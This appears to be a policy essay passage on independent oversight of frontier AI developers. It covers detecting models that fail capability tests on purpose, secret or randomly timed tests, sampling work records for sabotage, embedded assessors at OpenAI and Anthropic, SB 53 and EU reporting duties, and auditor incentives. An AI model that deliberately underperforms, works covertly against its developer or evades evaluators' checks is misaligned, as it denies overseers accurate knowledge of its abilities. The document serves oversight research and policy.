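Capability tests and training loss are worth pairing because a model that fails tests on purpose doesn't change its loss by doing so. If loss improves a lot and test scores don't, the developer has a reason to test again with more effort. Usage data can expose the same problem if the model repairs networks for customers but fails at the same work in tests. But the developer controls all of these measurements, so at least one indicator should come from elsewhere, such as a test that outsiders run or incident reports from victims.

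A second benchmark adds little information to the first if both have the same token budget. A measure of research pace also adds little to training loss if the company calculates the pace from the loss.

A second source of evidence also helps when nobody is cheating. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse. A count of flagged requests can look reassuring during such a gap.

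Staff surveys deserve little weight. METR (2026) reviewed the survey in Anthropic's February report on automated research and criticised its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, and it asked Anthropic to report indicators that would give earlier warning.

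### Making tests harder to prepare for

An outside tester could keep the water company's 40 exercises secret, so that engineers could not train the model on them or teach it to refuse exactly those tasks. But then other experts can't check whether the exercises resemble a real attack, contain errors or have become easier since last year. The tester can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the exercises beforehand, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed them, and release the exercises after retiring them. Experts could then check the test, but too late to influence the decision. The exercises are also hard to keep secret when the model runs on the developer's computers, which receive every question.

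Replacing the exercises each time makes leaks less harmful but scores harder to compare. If a model solves 60% of such exercises on average, its scores on two different sets of 20 could be 30 points apart by chance. The tester can run an older model on the new set to see whether that set is harder, but this adds to the cost.

A company can also fix the test in advance, including the model version, token budget, number of runs and alert threshold, which leaves it much less room to turn a score of 24 into 19. But it then can't respond well to surprises. If the model finds an unintended shortcut, the company must either accept a misleading score or depart from its plan. A public plan also shows everyone what to prepare for. Leaving a sealed copy with an outside evaluator avoids this, but the public then has to trust the evaluator. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* argues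 that assessments should disclose the system tested, its tools, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on the results. Readers could compare such a disclosure with the sealed plan.

Random timing makes it harder for a company to prepare a special version for the test or to keep a dangerous one away from it. If a company runs a dangerous version internally for 21 days of a 30-day month, a test on a random day that month has a 70% chance of catching it, while a test every six months could miss it. But thorough tests take weeks to prepare, and a half-trained model may score low. Surprise checks therefore suit inspections of records and tests that need little preparation. As a compromise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the most capable internal models of four companies and was designed to be repeated at intervals, whatever the companies'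 release dates.

If the developer bears the burden of proof, an unclear result counts against continuing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state safety claims and evaluators try to verify or falsify them. But nobody can fully prove an absence. If an evaluator reads 3,000 randomly chosen records of a model's work and finds no sabotage, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, or 10,000 cases among ten million records. The developer also chooses which claims to make, so evaluators need the right to add their own.

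### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Outsiders used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company and can examine its training, monitoring and procedures.

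In September 2026, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it examines | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
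| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no payment |
| Goodfire, which studies models' internal activity | Problems that arise during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

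These assessors can check whether OpenAI's tests and monitors overlook misbehaviour in the material they see. Their first assignments concern alignment and safeguards, so none of them is assigned to decide whether a model has reached High or Critical.

The assessors have less access than employees do. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

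Apollo can publish information from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not "simply because a finding is unfavorable", according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This protection is useful because repeated refusals would become public, but it can't replace the missing evidence.

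Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the conditions. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for its staff and for any further access, and it will publish which access requests OpenAI refuses. Most seriously, Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, so if Transluce found an internal model that behaved like the main attacker in the Hugging Face incident, it could tell the committee but not the public.

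Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit. But if assessors find that a model has crossed a threshold, the delay should end by the time the company decides to release the model.

### What Anthropic lets outsiders review

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The French news article *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the six evaluators' conclusions. However, it can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

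These terms are better than those of some earlier reviews. Five days after the announcement, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which METR had agreed to under the old arrangement. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to block publication, but it removed nothing. Reviewers working this way can find weak arguments, but they can't tell whether the company left out important evidence.

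METR has tried to narrow that gap with an "assurance checklist", which asks a developer to confirm the assumptions behind a test result. METR reported in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers about GPT-5 made it more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. A checklist takes little effort and requires specific statements rather than vague reassurance, so a company that wanted to mislead its reviewers would have to lie. In a review of Anthropic's sabotage report, however, METR could not publish the answers.

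Anthropic's policy makes a full external review of a Risk Report compulsory only when two conditions hold:

1. The report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated research.
2. The public version omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge the conclusions.

The first condition depends on Anthropic's own finding, the one outsiders would most want to check. Anthropic declared the threshold met in November because of expected future models, so it isn't clear that any present model counts as highly capable. A decision by any one of the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust is enough to meet the second condition. At least 200 employees see the full report and can object if the public version leaves out too much.

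The trust can request a review in any case. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for the August report, although METR reviewed parts of that report.

When a review is compulsory, Anthropic gives the reviewers a nearly complete report within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved the report by then, so the review can embarrass the company but doesn't delay a release. Anthropic says it may later require the review to come first. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, without judging whether its decisions were right.

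### The White House Accord and legal duties

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that leading AI companies signed in September 2026, includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. After the deadline, outsiders will know which companies have hired an auditor, but they can infer little from that about what the auditors may see or publish.

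Laws can penalize false or missing reports. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and publish how they define and assess their thresholds. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. That is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue, though a public finding that it had lied might do it more harm.

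Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories send the European AI Office a report on each model before releasing it in the EU, and make a first report of a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. According to the text that METR reproduces, they must define risk tiers that "are measurable" and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. The second requirement would address a gap in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which has no cybersecurity level above the one Astra reached. The Code also calls for independent external evaluation, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers that can't find qualified evaluators.

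Under both systems, officials depend mainly on what the developer measures and reports. They can compare an incident report with what a victim says, but they can't easily discover that a company tested its model with too few tokens. An employee may know this, so whistleblowers are valuable. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation, and it requires large developers to offer them an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer in another team who saw a manipulated test might not be protected. The EU Code is less direct, listing informing staff about whistleblower protection and not retaliating against them as signs of a healthy risk culture.

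Anthropic's policy lets all staff report suspected violations anonymously, and at least one recipient must be an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The policy also prevents the company from using non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns. Such channels reveal only what employees notice and are willing to report.

### The auditors' own incentives

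An auditor may soften its findings to keep a client. Suppose the water company pays its auditor $2 million a year, and a harsh report would lower the chance of renewal from 90% to 60%. The harsh report would cost the auditor $600,000 in expected fees. If a mild report carried a 5% risk of a scandal that would cost the auditor $5 million, its expected cost would be only $250,000, so the mild report would be more profitable even though the danger is real. If a common fund paid the auditor and the company had no say in renewal, the auditor would not lose that $600,000 by reporting honestly.

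Anthropic accepts this point. It pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that both firms expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture has many other clients and could survive losing Anthropic. But it also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so a frightening report could hurt the rest of its business.

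Refusing payment removes only part of the pressure on evaluators. METR takes no money for its risk assessments but receives access and tokens from AI companies, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. An evaluator that offends a developer could lose the access its research and reputation depend on. Working relationships can also lead to jobs or acquisitions. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Some evaluators may instead be tempted to exaggerate, since alarming findings attract attention and donations.

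Hiring more auditors doesn't solve this if they share the same weakness. OpenAI chose all four of its assessors and controls what each can see, so it could mislead them all by withholding the same records. A government tester such as AISI would probably add more than a fifth assessor on similar terms, because its budget doesn't depend on OpenAI. But it too needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before release.
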